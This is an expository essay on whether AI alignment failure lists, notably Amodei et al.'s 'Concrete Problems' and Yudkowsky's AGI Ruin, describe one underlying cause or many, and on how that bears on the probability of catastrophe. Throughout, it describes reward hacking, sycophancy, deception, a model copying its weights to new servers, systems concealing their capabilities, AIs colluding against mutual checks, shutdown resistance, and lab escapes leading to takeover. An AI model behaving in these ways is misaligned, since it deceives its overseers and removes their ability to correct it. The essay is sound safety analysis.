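# Whether AI alignment failures share a common cause, and what that does to the probability of failure

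## The failure lists and the idea of a shared cause

AI alignment is the attempt to build artificial intelligence that pursues the objectives people intend it to have; *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) gives nearly the same definition. For at least a decade, researchers have published failure lists, which describe separate ways the attempt could go wrong. Several writers have argued that many of these failures have a single cause. Whether they are right matters for estimating how likely failure is, because a reader of a list of forty dangers will tend to count them as forty chances for disaster.

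### How developers make a language model

Much of the present discussion concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a continuation. The network consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Its behaviour comes from training rather than from rules someone wrote. A training algorithm compares the network's output with a target, shifts the weights slightly to bring the output closer, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

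The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review whose writing team included more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of training. In pretraining, developers train the network on billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio, and it gradually picks up their patterns. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to be helpful or honest. Developers then fine-tune the base model by training it further on a smaller, selected set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions, until its output resembles them.

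So far the model has only imitated. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts at a task, and each attempt receives a numerical score called the reward. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of the score used in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The language model is then trained to raise that predicted score, minus a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces the human judges with another AI model. With verifiable rewards, a program judges the answer, for instance by running code against tests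 or comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known solution. Verifiable rewards are the clearest case of outcome-based training, which is reinforcement learning that rewards the final result of an attempt regardless of the steps that led to it, so a fabricated argument may receive the same reward as a valid proof if both end on the right line.

None of these scores is the thing developers want. Each is a proxy, a measurable stand-in. Wang and colleagues write the difference as

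Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

where x is the prompt, y is the model's output, r* is the worth of that output by the developers' real standard, and r̃ is the reward that training computes. Nobody can observe r* directly, which is why developers need a proxy in the first place. Early in training the two mostly agree, since better answers do tend to score higher. Harder optimization pushes the model towards unusual outputs, of a kind the evaluator has rarely or never met, and there score and quality come apart. Economists and machine-learning researchers know this pattern as Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

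### Four kinds of failure

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a system misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society at large. Misalignment can arise from a faulty proxy for the intended goal. In an experiment the report cites, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. Misalignment can also arise when a system learns the wrong lesson from good training data. Researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

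Four failures come up constantly in the literature.

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded when its environment is free of messes might cover a mess so that its camera no longer detects it.

Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or useful. For example, someone shows a chatbot a weak business plan, mentions having just quit a job to pursue it, and gets warm praise.

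Deception is producing output that leads others to a false belief that serves some goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a game-playing AI that excused its failure to respond to another player by claiming it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

Power-seeking is acquiring or keeping more access, resources or freedom of action than the task requires. An assistant asked to book one holiday might keep its owner's bank login afterwards, because a login is useful for almost any later errand. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) describes power-seeking as a way of keeping options open, which raises what a system can achieve under many different objectives. A system can therefore pursue power even if power is not its goal. This idea is usually called instrumental convergence.

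Words such as "deception" here describe a system's outputs and their effects, and do not imply consciousness or feeling. Researchers have observed reward hacking, sycophancy and deception in real models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers work published before December 2025, contains less evidence of power-seeking. It includes at least one laboratory study in which a model copied code and weights to new servers when it had the opportunity. The experimenters had told the model that the code and weights were its own.

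These failures overlap. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* reports a classification in which sycophancy is one of three types of deception, alongside strategic deception and reasoning that departs systematically from the truth. Wang and colleagues classify sycophancy as reward hacking, since flattery is an easy way to win a rater's approval. The flattering reply to the business plan could therefore appear on a failure list once, twice or three times, depending on who writes it.

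### Two lists

The more modest of two much-discussed lists is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016). It describes five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Its purpose was partly to change the tone of the conversation. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the Google research blog post announcing the paper, Olah (2016) complained that most earlier discussion had been hypothetical and speculative, and called for grounding it in real machine-learning research. The paper holds that one can discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligence, and the five problems were chosen to be ready for experiments at the time.

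The five problems fall under three origins, according to where in the design process things go wrong, and the cleaning robot illustrates all of them:

- The designer may specify the wrong objective. This produces negative side effects (the robot knocks over a vase because that is the faster route) and reward hacking.
- The designer may know the right objective but find it too expensive to check often. This is the problem of scalable oversight: the robot should bin a stray sweet wrapper and set aside a stray phone, yet it can only occasionally ask people whether they have lost anything.
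- The objective may be right and the learning may still go wrong. The robot may try something disastrous while exploring, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet, or it may carry habits that were fine in an office onto a factory floor.

Amodei and colleagues thus traced their five problems to three causes. They also came close to a shared-cause argument in their discussion of side effects. They thought it more promising to attack side effects in general than to have each designer fix them separately for each task, because knocking over furniture is bad in nearly every task and a remedy that worked for one robot might transfer to others. They also named three trends that could amplify the problems: the growing use of reinforcement learning, more complex agents and environments, and greater autonomy. This is a weaker claim than saying that the trends cause the problems, since on their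 account the problems can exist without any of the three.

The second list, *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), is longer and far darker. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published it on 5 June 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early debate about AI risk took place. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Yudkowsky wanted to answer the reasons people had given him for thinking that humanity would survive AGI. These differed from person to person, which is why the list is what he calls "a poorly organized list of individual rants". It has 43 numbered points, preceded by three preliminary remarks numbered −3 to −1. Points 1 to 9 argue that the problem is lethal and that no easier version of it is available, points 10 to 36 cover the technical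 difficulties, and points 37 to 43 concern the state of the research field.

The figure of 43 deserves little weight, because MIRI later published an edited version that makes much the same technical case but whose numbering stops at 36 and whose closing section is continuous prose. The difference in what each list counts as failure matters more for any comparison. Amodei and colleagues count a broken vase as a failure. Yudkowsky asks only for a significant chance that any humans survive, and argues that current methods are not on course to achieve even that.

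### Five candidates for a shared cause

A shared cause is one factor that produces several of the listed failures, so that removing it would make all of them rarer. The experiment with persuasive answers shows why the idea is attractive. The systems earned approval without doing better work, which is reward hacking, and they left evaluators with false beliefs, which looks a lot like deception. More generally, *AI Deception* (2025) says that deception can be the optimal strategy for exploiting a flawed objective. Wang and colleagues go furthest, proposing a single hypothesis that treats padded answers, sycophancy, made-up reasoning and tampering with the evaluator as different ways of exploiting the gap Δ. But even this hypothesis needs three interacting forces: a reward that discards most of what people care about, strong optimization against that reward, and evaluators and models that adapt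 to each other. They offer it as a framework for a survey of published findings, which does not test it.

Five candidates dominate the wider debate:

- Outcome-based training rewards whatever gets the result, so on this account it teaches shortcuts, flattery and concealment whenever those pay better than honest work.
- The limits of human evaluation are a candidate because the people who supply or design the reward make systematic errors and cannot check everything a capable system produces, and a model that trains on their judgments learns the errors along with the rest.
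- The generalization gap is the claimed tendency of an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its alignment does, which MIRI's edition of Yudkowsky's list presents as a central result.
- Opacity is the inability of developers to read off, or to set directly, what goals a trained network has learned; even the reasoning a model writes out is an unsure guide, and *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* recounts experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, in which plausible written reasoning routinely failed to match the computation inside the network.
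- Competition between developers creates pressure to put speed ahead of risk management, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, and could thereby weaken every precaution at the same time.

These candidate causes arise at different points in the development of a model. Outcome-based training and human evaluation concern the training signal, the generalization gap and opacity concern the network itself, and competition concerns the market. More than one of them could be real, and one could contribute to another. For example, a company in a hurry may settle for a cruder reward.

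### Why one cause cuts both ways

Long lists of possible failures lend themselves to a disjunctive argument, which holds that an outcome is likely because any one of many routes is enough to reach it. Nate Soares of MIRI, who posts as So8res, made this kind of argument in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022). He put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90 percent and treated ruin as the default outcome. He supported the figure with a long list of things that have to go right for humanity to survive, covering the state of the world, the technical work and the inner workings of whichever organisation builds AGI first.

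Failures on a list that share a cause are not independent. A used-car buyer might worry that the headlights, radio, central locking and starter motor could each fail. If all four worries stem from an old battery, treating them as independent will make the buyer overestimate the chance of at least one failure, and replacing the battery will resolve most of them. So8res anticipated this objection and accepted it. He wrote that his items are correlated, chiefly through humanity's general competence, and that listing more problems cannot push the odds of survival below the chance that he has misjudged that competence. He remained pessimistic because he thinks that competence is low.

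But a single cause can also make matters worse. Reliability engineers use the term common-cause failure when several components fail for the same reason, as when a basement flood knocks out both the main generator and its backup. AI developers similarly stack safeguards, a practice known as defence-in-depth, in the hope that one layer will catch what another misses. Suppose the shared cause is that human reviewers cannot recognise a certain kind of subtly wrong answer. Training would reward such answers, and reviewers of the same ability would pass them in tests before release. The employee who checks the system's work once it is in use would also pass them, so the three safeguards would give about as much protection as one.

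If the failures share a cause, a long list of them overstates the number of independent ways to fail, but the safeguards may also be less independent than their number implies. Which effect is larger depends on what the cause is and how much it affects the safeguards, and nobody can learn either from the length of the list.

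## Deciding whether a list names one difficulty or many

A list of failures can be long because there are many dangers, or because the same danger came up in several arguments. *AGI Ruin* is long for both reasons, since two optimists with different hopes could each prompt Yudkowsky to make a separate point about the same difficulty. A reader has to work out how many distinct failures the list contains before asking whether they share a cause.

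### Labels and merging

MIRI's edition of the list puts the technical points into four groups. Points 10 to 15 concern the "distributional leap", the change from the situations where developers train a system to those where they use it. Points 16 to 24 concern outer alignment, which means finding an objective that a powerful system could safely pursue, and inner alignment, which means getting the system to adopt that objective. Points 25 to 33 cover the difficulty of understanding a system's thinking and checking its proposals. Points 34 to 36 are objections to some remaining schemes, such as keeping the system sealed off from the world.

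The groups follow subject matter, and each contains entries of different kinds. Four labels bring out the differences:

- A mechanism explains why a failure would happen. In point 27, Yudkowsky argues that training a system against a detector of bad thoughts also trains it to have bad thoughts that the detector misses.
- A behaviour is something the system would do, such as choosing its outputs so that observers misjudge how capable it is (point 31).
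- A circumstance makes success harder without producing any failure itself. In point 26, a developer finds a dangerous plan inside its system and declines to run it, but still does not know how to build a safe one, and a rival builds the dangerous kind two years later.
- A rejected remedy is a proposal that the author expects to fail. Point 35 rejects the idea of setting AIs to check one another, on the ground that sufficiently advanced systems would strike a deal.

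Only the mechanisms on a list are direct candidates for causes. Several mechanisms might produce the same behaviour, and a rejected remedy does not add a way to fail. Similarly, a dead smoke alarm does not make a house more likely to catch fire, although a fire there will do more damage.

The next step is to merge points that describe the same difficulty. Two points count as one if neither could be true without the other. If one point is a special case of another, only the general one counts. Two different arguments for the same conclusion also describe one difficulty, but it helps to note both, because if one is refuted, the other still supports the conclusion.

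### Twelve points and six claims

Here are twelve of the technical points in plain words, each with the label that best fits its main claim.

| Point | Claim | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Developers cannot train a system by letting it do lethal things, so alignment learned in safe conditions has to carry over to dangerous ones | Circumstance |
| 11 | Nobody can afford a million practice runs at a task big enough to matter, so alignment has to carry over from cheaper tasks | Circumstance |
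| 12 | A rise in intelligence is itself a change of conditions, and problems may first appear, or return, after it | Circumstance |
| 13 | Many problems of superintelligence will not arise naturally in systems weak enough to be safe | Circumstance |
| 14 | A system may consider killing and replacing its programmers in earnest only once it could succeed | Behaviour |
| 16 | Training hard on an exact objective does not put that objective inside the system | Mechanism |
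| 17 | Nobody has a general method for putting a chosen property inside a system, or for checking that it is there | Mechanism |
| 18 | Reward is an unreliable sign of good conduct, because fooling or replacing the people who give it also earns reward | Mechanism |
| 19 | No known training method aims a system at things in the world rather than at its own inputs and rewards | Mechanism |
| 21 | The world corrects false beliefs but not wrong goals, so abilities carry over further than alignment | Mechanism |
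| 22 | General competence has a simple core and alignment has none, so abilities carry over further than alignment | Mechanism |
| 23 | Accepting correction conflicts with pursuing almost any goal | Mechanism |

Points 10 and 11 and the first half of point 12 all conclude that alignment will have to survive a large change of conditions, so I count them as one claim, the shift. They give different reasons for the change: danger in point 10, cost in point 11, and the growth of intelligence in point 12. A cheap and perfect simulator would remove the argument from cost but leave the other two in place.

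The rest of point 12 belongs with points 13 and 14, since all of them concern problems that appear late. In point 13, Yudkowsky considers a system that deliberately looks better behaved than it is. He guesses that this problem is about average in how early it appears, and infers that about half of the problems of superintelligence will first appear after it, though he admits he doesn't know the order in which they will come. Point 14 describes the extreme case, a problem that may not appear until the system is fully dangerous.

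Yudkowsky does some of the remaining merging himself. He opens points 17 and 19 with "more generally", and each widens the point before it. Points 16 and 17 are therefore one claim, about controlling what forms inside a system, and points 18 and 19 are another, about pointing a system at things in the world. Points 21 and 22 are both arguments for the generalization gap. Point 23 is separate and concerns corrigibility, which means allowing people to correct a system or shut it down. MIRI looked for a formula describing an agent that would allow its own shutdown without trying to cause it, and did not find one.

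The twelve points reduce to six claims: the shift, late appearance, inner control, pointing, the gap and corrigibility. This count is a matter of judgement. Treating late appearance as part of the shift would give five claims, and counting every argument separately would give nine.

The six claims describe fewer than six separate routes to disaster. The shift from safe to dangerous conditions and the gap between how well abilities and alignment carry over form a single route, because failure requires both. A system could pass through the shift safely if its alignment carried over as well as its abilities did, and the gap does no harm while a system stays in familiar conditions. Corrigibility matters only when there is something to correct, as Yudkowsky recognises in point 24, where he contrasts a system that wants exactly what people want with one that wants something else but defers to them.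 Inner control and pointing are the strongest candidates for separate obstacles. Yudkowsky argues in point 18 that a system that had absorbed its reward signal perfectly would still be lethal, so solving inner control would not solve pointing.

Merging claims establishes only which ones are distinct, and distinct claims may still have a common source. If they do, treating each claim in a disjunctive argument as an independent chance of ruin would overstate the number of separate chances.

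### Three proposals for the core

In 2022, participants in a training programme for alignment researchers wanted to work on the hardest part of the problem, so they argued in a shared document about which part that was. *The Core of the Alignment Problem is* (2022), the tidied version of that document, makes a case for each of twelve candidates. Two are outer and inner alignment as wholes. The other ten are narrower:

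- Under outer alignment come pointing at anything in the world, distribution shift, corrigibility and Goodhart's law.
- Under inner alignment come learned optimizers (networks that have picked up a goal of their own which happened to score well in training), the translation of human concepts into a machine's, the seizure of the reward mechanism, and deception.
- Outside both come the building of AI that does not act as an agent, and the "sharp left turn", a sudden move from narrow abilities to general ones.

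The participants settled on distribution shift. They argued that it explains why learned optimizers are dangerous and why translating concepts matters, and that it fits well with the sharp left turn. They defined it broadly, as the problem of pointing robustly at the right goal in unfamiliar conditions or under extreme optimization, which includes two of the rival candidates, pointing and Goodhart's law. In their conclusion, they did not try to derive deception or corrigibility from it.

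The participants listed "cruxes" under most of the candidates. A commenter objected that a crux is a claim that would change your mind if you stopped believing it, whereas many of the listed claims only supported the candidate, and one participant agreed. The choice of distribution shift therefore rests on how neatly it organises the other candidates, and the participants thought readers should take away the list of framings rather than the winner.

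Soares proposes the generalization gap in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), arguing for it largely by analogy with human evolution. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* observes that the proposal elaborates a point already in Yudkowsky's list. Soares calls the gap "slightly upstream" of two other core problems, directing a capable system towards a chosen objective and keeping it corrigible. Both appear in Yudkowsky's test, in which an AI must put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells, and then do nothing else. Copying the cells requires great ability, making strawberries rather than something else requires direction, and stopping afterwards requires corrigibility or something close to it.

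Soares imagines a company that trains its systems in many games and simulations. The systems learn to follow objectives given in English and to let certain characters remove them from a game, so the company concludes that alignment is easy. Then the systems' abilities spread far beyond the training environments, and both learned behaviors fail because a general planner has reasons to avoid shutdown that a game-player did not. The same event undoes both behaviors, as we would expect if the failures shared a cause.

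The story assumes, though, that training had successfully directed the systems before the leap. If Yudkowsky is right about pointing, training may have taught them only to earn reward, and closing the gap would then make them keep that wrong goal in new conditions. MIRI also failed to write down a formula for corrigibility, which was a failure of theory and involved no AI making a leap. The gap could worsen both problems without causing either. Soares himself describes it modestly, as "slightly" upstream and "one of the most central" challenges.

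*The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, a post on the LessWrong forum, makes the most explicit claim that a single difficulty lies behind the rest. RL is reinforcement learning. Its author calls Yudkowsky's list "eclectic" and wants the principles that would generate such a list, leaving aside competition, regulation and plain incompetence. The argument goes as follows:

1. Nobody can write down in advance the relationship they want between a machine and a particular person. If the machine must obey whoever has access to a certain terminal, it could seize the terminal and become its own master.
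2. The machine therefore has to learn the relationship. People's preferences are too rich to read off a fixed set of examples, so it must act, observe the results and adjust. This requires competence before alignment is complete.
3. Machine learning is fragile, and engineers normally cope by releasing a system, seeing what goes wrong and repairing it.
4. A sufficiently competent learner can interfere with the repair, so early mistakes become permanent.

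In the author's thought experiment, engineers scan a person's brain and run the copy on a computer. The copy would have that person's preferences from the start, so it would never be competent but not yet aligned. The difficulty would largely disappear, which suggests that the argument does depend on the learning period. But the author also says that interference "catastrophically amplifies" errors in training, so something else must produce those errors. A commenter replied that there are several core problems.

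These three proposals conflict less than they appear to, because each can describe a stage of the same failure. A system might enter new conditions (distribution shift), carry over its abilities but not its goals (the generalization gap), and then resist repair (interference). Preventing any one stage would avert that particular failure, so anyone who believes the whole account can fairly call any stage the core without having found a shared cause.

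### Reasons to keep the difficulties apart

Christiano (2022), who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), answered *AGI Ruin* in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* and accepted much of it. He thinks there is probably no reward function that anyone would be happy to have an arbitrarily intelligent system maximise, that training on a reward does not in general produce a system motivated by that reward, and that an AI will learn a good model of the world more reliably than a habit of being nice. These views are close to points 18, 16 and 21 respectively.

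He rejects much of the argument about the shift. He argues that developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually grows, so foreseeable methods don't require one drastic leap. Against point 11, he expects early powerful systems to learn smaller tasks with quick feedback and then combine those abilities in large projects. Against point 13, he argues that researchers can study deceptive good behaviour in advance. If they fail to solve it, disaster follows regardless of any other problems it hides, and if they succeed, they can then study those problems. He concludes that hidden problems do little to change the overall odds. He also thinks MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility is weak evidence, because little effort has gone into the subject and MIRI would fail at most problems that established fields solve routinely.

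Christiano coherently doubts the leap while still worrying about pointing, so the claims are at least logically separable. But they could still share a cause. A driver can believe that the radio is dead and the headlights work, even if a flat battery has disabled both.

He also compares Yudkowsky's list with ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. By his count the report contains at least ten difficulties as serious as the roughly twenty technical ones in *AGI Ruin*, and about half of the ten overlap with Yudkowsky's. This looks like evidence that the true number is larger than either list suggests, but the ten examples also need to be checked for repetition. Three of them give different reasons for the same failure, in which a system learns to report what a human would say instead of what is true. It might do this because it trained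 on human errors, because it already had a model of human judgement to reuse, or because such a model was simpler to learn than the intended answer.

Alex Turner's more basic objection, in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, is that some of the listed difficulties come from how researchers have divided the problem. On the usual division, developers must find an objective that captures what they want so well that a powerful optimizer cannot exploit it, and then make the system care about exactly that objective. Turner thinks both tasks are unnecessary and that finding an unexploitable objective looks harder than alignment itself.

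Suppose developers want a system that makes diamonds. They build a grader that estimates how many diamonds each plan will yield, and they succeed in making the system care about the grader's score. Because the system cares about the score and not about diamonds, it will search for plans that fool the grader. Turner is 95 percent confident that such plans will exist for any grader of real-world tasks. The developers must then harden the grader against their own system. Turner would rather train the system to care about diamonds directly.

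He argues that this is possible because reward works more like a chisel than a description of the desired values. It strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action, so it need not resemble the values it helps produce. He notes that people did not get their values by adopting a perfectly robust grading procedure, and that human values are the only human-compatible ones known to have arisen in a general intelligence.

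If Turner is right, the fact that a reward signal can mislead (point 18) is a reason to reject one plan, building a system that maximises the signal, rather than an obstacle to every plan. His argument barely affects point 17, because developers who cannot see what a network is learning may still train it to learn the wrong thing. Turner's optimism about controlling what a network learns is itself conditional on "if we knew what we were doing".

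In reply to Turner, *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* accepts that present systems may not aim at reward, but argues that training on long and varied tasks strongly favours planning to maximise it. A system that performed just as well but had learned some stranger goal would not be much more reassuring. Turner's argument is therefore a good reason to remove a difficulty from the list only if developers can find training that reliably produces the goals they want, and it does not show how to do that.

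### The graveyard of failed proposals

The hard-core post has another argument for a single difficulty. Approaches to alignment differ widely, its author observes, yet there is an "expansive graveyard of failed proposals", which suggests a common culprit. Let F stand for the fact that the known proposals have failed. Bayes' rule gives the effect of F on the odds that a single core exists:

P(core | F) / P(no core | F) = [P(F | core) / P(F | no core)] × [P(core) / P(no core)]

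The failures are evidence for a common core only to the extent that they would be more likely if one existed than if it did not. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of all the proposals failing is 0.9 with a core and 0.8 without one. The likelihood ratio is then 1.125, so someone who began at even odds should raise their probability that a core exists to about 53 percent.

There are good reasons to expect failure whether the list names one difficulty or many. Alignment might contain several unrelated obstacles, each hard enough to defeat a young field. The proposals may also share a flaw, which could be mistaken for a single difficulty in alignment itself. Turner explains some of the failures this way. Researchers have failed to specify safe objectives for making diamonds, protecting people and moving strawberries onto a plate. These goals differ enormously in complexity, so he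 blames what the attempts had in common, the search for an objective that no optimizer could exploit. That search is a common cause of failure, but researchers could abandon it.

Soares also thinks that current approaches resemble one another, but he draws a gloomier conclusion. He holds that nearly all of them either assume away the generalization gap or address other problems. If so, their failure shows that researchers have neglected the gap, but it doesn't show how many other obstacles a proposal would meet after dealing with it.

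The cases discussed in the hard-core post do not all fail for the same reason either. Its author faults assistance games, in which a machine infers what a person wants from what the person does, because they require people to be perfectly rational or require someone to specify every departure from rationality. Methods for reading an AI's thoughts fail because a misaligned system benefits from becoming unreadable. The author could answer that both objections belong to one argument, in which the difficulty of writing down the target forces developers to rely on learning, and learning invites interference from the system being trained. But that argument needs both difficulties to work. AI trained only to predict is even harder to explain by a single cause. The author suspects that such systems are less likely to interfere with their training, but objects that they would be much less useful.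 If they largely avoid the proposed common cause and still fall short for another reason, that is evidence for a second obstacle.

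## Separating causes of failure from conditions that make it unrecoverable

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky attributes most of the danger to point 3, that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. This point does not explain why an AI would go wrong. He writes in MIRI's edition of the list that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas work.

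Having only one try is an unrecoverability condition, a circumstance that doesn't cause a failure, as a system's bad goal might, but prevents people from noticing or undoing it. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) includes an example that illustrates the difference, though he uses it for another purpose. France began building the Maginot Line, a chain of border forts, in 1929. French generals expected the Ardennes forest to delay an invasion for at least three days, but the German army got through quickly, and France had no second attempt. A commenter on the post pointed out that Germany also had only one attempt, and its plan worked. The French plan failed because the generals were wrong about the forest, and the lack of a second attempt made that failure unrecoverable.

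### Why lists mix the two

Causes of failure and conditions that make it unrecoverable both raise the probability of catastrophe, so an explanation of why catastrophe is likely can reasonably include both. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) gives ten reasons. The first is that AI will probably overtake human scientists very soon after it can do science at all, and the eighth is that the world is not taking the danger seriously. Neither explains how a system comes to have the wrong goal. The ninth partly explains this: developers cannot train a system against real examples of an AI killing people, so they have to use flawed proxies. It also includes opacity, which makes a failure harder to notice.

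Conditions are also easy to mistake for a shared cause because they affect every failure on the list. If people could always undo their mistakes, reward hacking, sycophancy and power-seeking would all lead to catastrophe less often, even though they would be just as common.

### A formula with three factors

The distinction is easier to see when the probability of catastrophe is split into three parts:

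P(catastrophe) = P(failure arises) × P(it is missed, given that it arises) × P(it cannot be undone, given that it is missed)

Here, a failure arises when a system acquires a tendency that would do serious harm given the opportunity. Causes of failure raise the first factor, and conditions that make a failure unrecoverable raise the second or third.

As an invented example, suppose the probability that a failure arises is 0.3, the probability that people miss it is 0.5, and the probability that they then cannot undo it is 0.2. The probability of catastrophe is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.03, or 3 percent. If nothing can be undone, the last factor becomes 1 and catastrophe becomes five times as likely, at 15 percent, although the cause of failure has not changed. Halving the probability that a failure arises would then reduce the risk to 7.5 percent, still 2.5 times the original 3 percent.

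A condition that makes failure unrecoverable can also be fully present and add very little risk. Joe Carlsmith, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, gives the example of drinking from a bottle of water. If the water contains a deadly poison, the drinker can't learn from the mistake, so in a sense the first sip is a critical try. Nobody worries about this because the water is almost certainly fine. In the formula, the last factor is 1 and the first is close to zero.

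The formula assumes that noticing a failure in time is enough to prevent catastrophe. If it is not, the calculation needs a second term. Suppose people notice half of all failures but fail to stop one in ten of those. The second term is then 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 1.5 percent, which brings the total to 4.5 percent. This term includes cases where a rival proceeds anyway, as in point 26.

### Speed, lost contact and loss of control

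Fast capability growth can make a failure harder to recover from, and it can also cause one. In point 1, Yudkowsky warns that AI progress will not, by default, be slow enough for people to react easily. Having less time makes a failure harder to notice and undo. In point 15, he argues that a sharp gain in ability may break many of the properties that alignment relied on at about the same time, which would make a failure more likely to occur. An entry for "fast progress" therefore has to be split into these two effects before anyone can assess its contribution.

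Two space probes in *Irretrievability* show the difference between missing a failure and being unable to undo it. NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapour leaked unnoticed into its feed lines during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers of the Viking 1 lander had made its software updatable by radio so that they could fix problems. In 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery, and it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. They knew they had lost contact, but they could no longer send a correction.

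For AI, the most serious version of the Viking problem is a permanent loss of human control. Carlsmith ties the first critical try to a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning roughly that AIs could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. He distinguishes four kinds:

- A single AI could take over without help from any other.
- A group of AIs could take over by coordinating, and would be able to coordinate.
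- A group could disempower people without coordinating, if its members all sought power within a short period.
- A group could do the same even if its members acted over a long period.

AIs with such an advantage might never use it, so the advantage is a condition rather than a failure. It also depends partly on people's defences. Carlsmith describes one AI escaping from a laboratory and copying itself onto servers in one country, and a second AI later doing the same in another. People may have regained control before the second escape begins if the two are six months apart, but may have to deal with both at once if they are only days apart. Better defences could reduce the danger from a given pair of escapes without making either AI less likely to attempt one.

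### How much people can learn before the critical try

Christiano's first objection in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* is that Yudkowsky often conflates two claims. Christiano agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but not that they can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. He argues that researchers already have small models of alignment failures to study and interpretability standards they can't yet meet. He worries more about institutions, because companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, which means nothing will force them to solve it before it is too late.

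In point 3, Yudkowsky says that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems, so he does not make the stronger claim there. One commenter, rereading the 2022 text, called Christiano's paraphrase a mild exaggeration, since other parts of the list are extremely negative about the value of such information. In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky says that the question is whether people will have learned enough. NASA had flown earlier probes, tested its equipment in conditions meant to resemble space, and knew the relevant physics. This helped the Mars Observer get most of the way to Mars, but the mission still failed.

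There are two main reasons to doubt that early lessons will be enough. First, some problems may not appear until a system is dangerous. Yudkowsky's example in point 14 is a system that has the option of replacing its programmers. Researchers could try to produce such problems early in the laboratory, but he says in point 13 that they would have to predict every problem that matters, succeed in producing each one, and find solutions that still work when the problem arises in a dangerous system.

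Second, early fixes may not carry over. Yudkowsky expects that training a weak system not to seize power in a toy setting would produce a patchwork of local corrections that would break once a far more intelligent system was thinking very different thoughts. He supports this prediction about how training works with argument, not an experiment.

Carlsmith accepts that nobody could learn from a failure that ends humanity, but he distinguishes this from the claim that people cannot learn enough from safer situations. Engineers sometimes get complicated things right the first time by practising in conditions that are similar enough but less dangerous. His example is the moon landing. The lack of a second try does not settle whether AI developers can do the same.

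The two sides can misunderstand each other because they are discussing different factors in the formula. Yudkowsky's point is about the last factor, which is close to 1 once an AI can take over. Experiments on weaker systems mainly reduce the first two, by making failures rarer and easier to spot. Sam Marks, another critic quoted in the discussion of *Irretrievability*, thinks that each new level of capability brings some probability of irrecoverable catastrophe. He thinks preparation with weaker AIs can lower that probability substantially, but he and Yudkowsky disagree about how much.

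### The gap between Before and After

Yudkowsky and Soares restate the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and in its online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*. "Before" is the period when AI is not yet powerful enough to kill everyone, and "After" is the period when it is. Developers need methods that work After, but they have to do all their testing Before.

They compare this to making a co-worker called Bob dictator of a country. You could first make him mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople could still beat him up and deny him the real job, so good behaviour there wouldn't tell you what he would do with an army. The authors argue that fooling an AI into thinking it had a real chance to take over wouldn't solve this, because an AI that falls for the trick is less capable than the one you are worried about.

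The main published reply, Clara Collier's review *More Was Possible* (September 2025), objects to the book's claim that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test." Collier thinks this claim assumes that today's systems differ so much from a superintelligence that studying them can teach us nothing. She argues that if AI improves continuously, people will have more than one shot. She reports that Yudkowsky denies relying on a fast takeoff, a rapid jump from below human ability to far above it, but she does not see how his argument for near-certain doom works without one. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion of her review replied that the book's disaster story does not depend on runaway self-improvement. The AI in the story considers improving itself but holds back because it has not worked out how to align the improved version.

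Gradual progress could make the gap much easier to cross, but it does not remove it, because some system, or group of systems, must still be the first that could take over. In the comments on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an alignment researcher argued that AIs will do longer and more responsible work with each generation, and that any tendency to pursue hidden goals would cause growing failures along the way. The researcher thought it would be strange for AIs to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else, and that if disaster came anyway, people would have "had many shots and missed them all". Another participant answered that even if people improved monitoring after each of those failures, its first real test would still come when an AI could actually take over.

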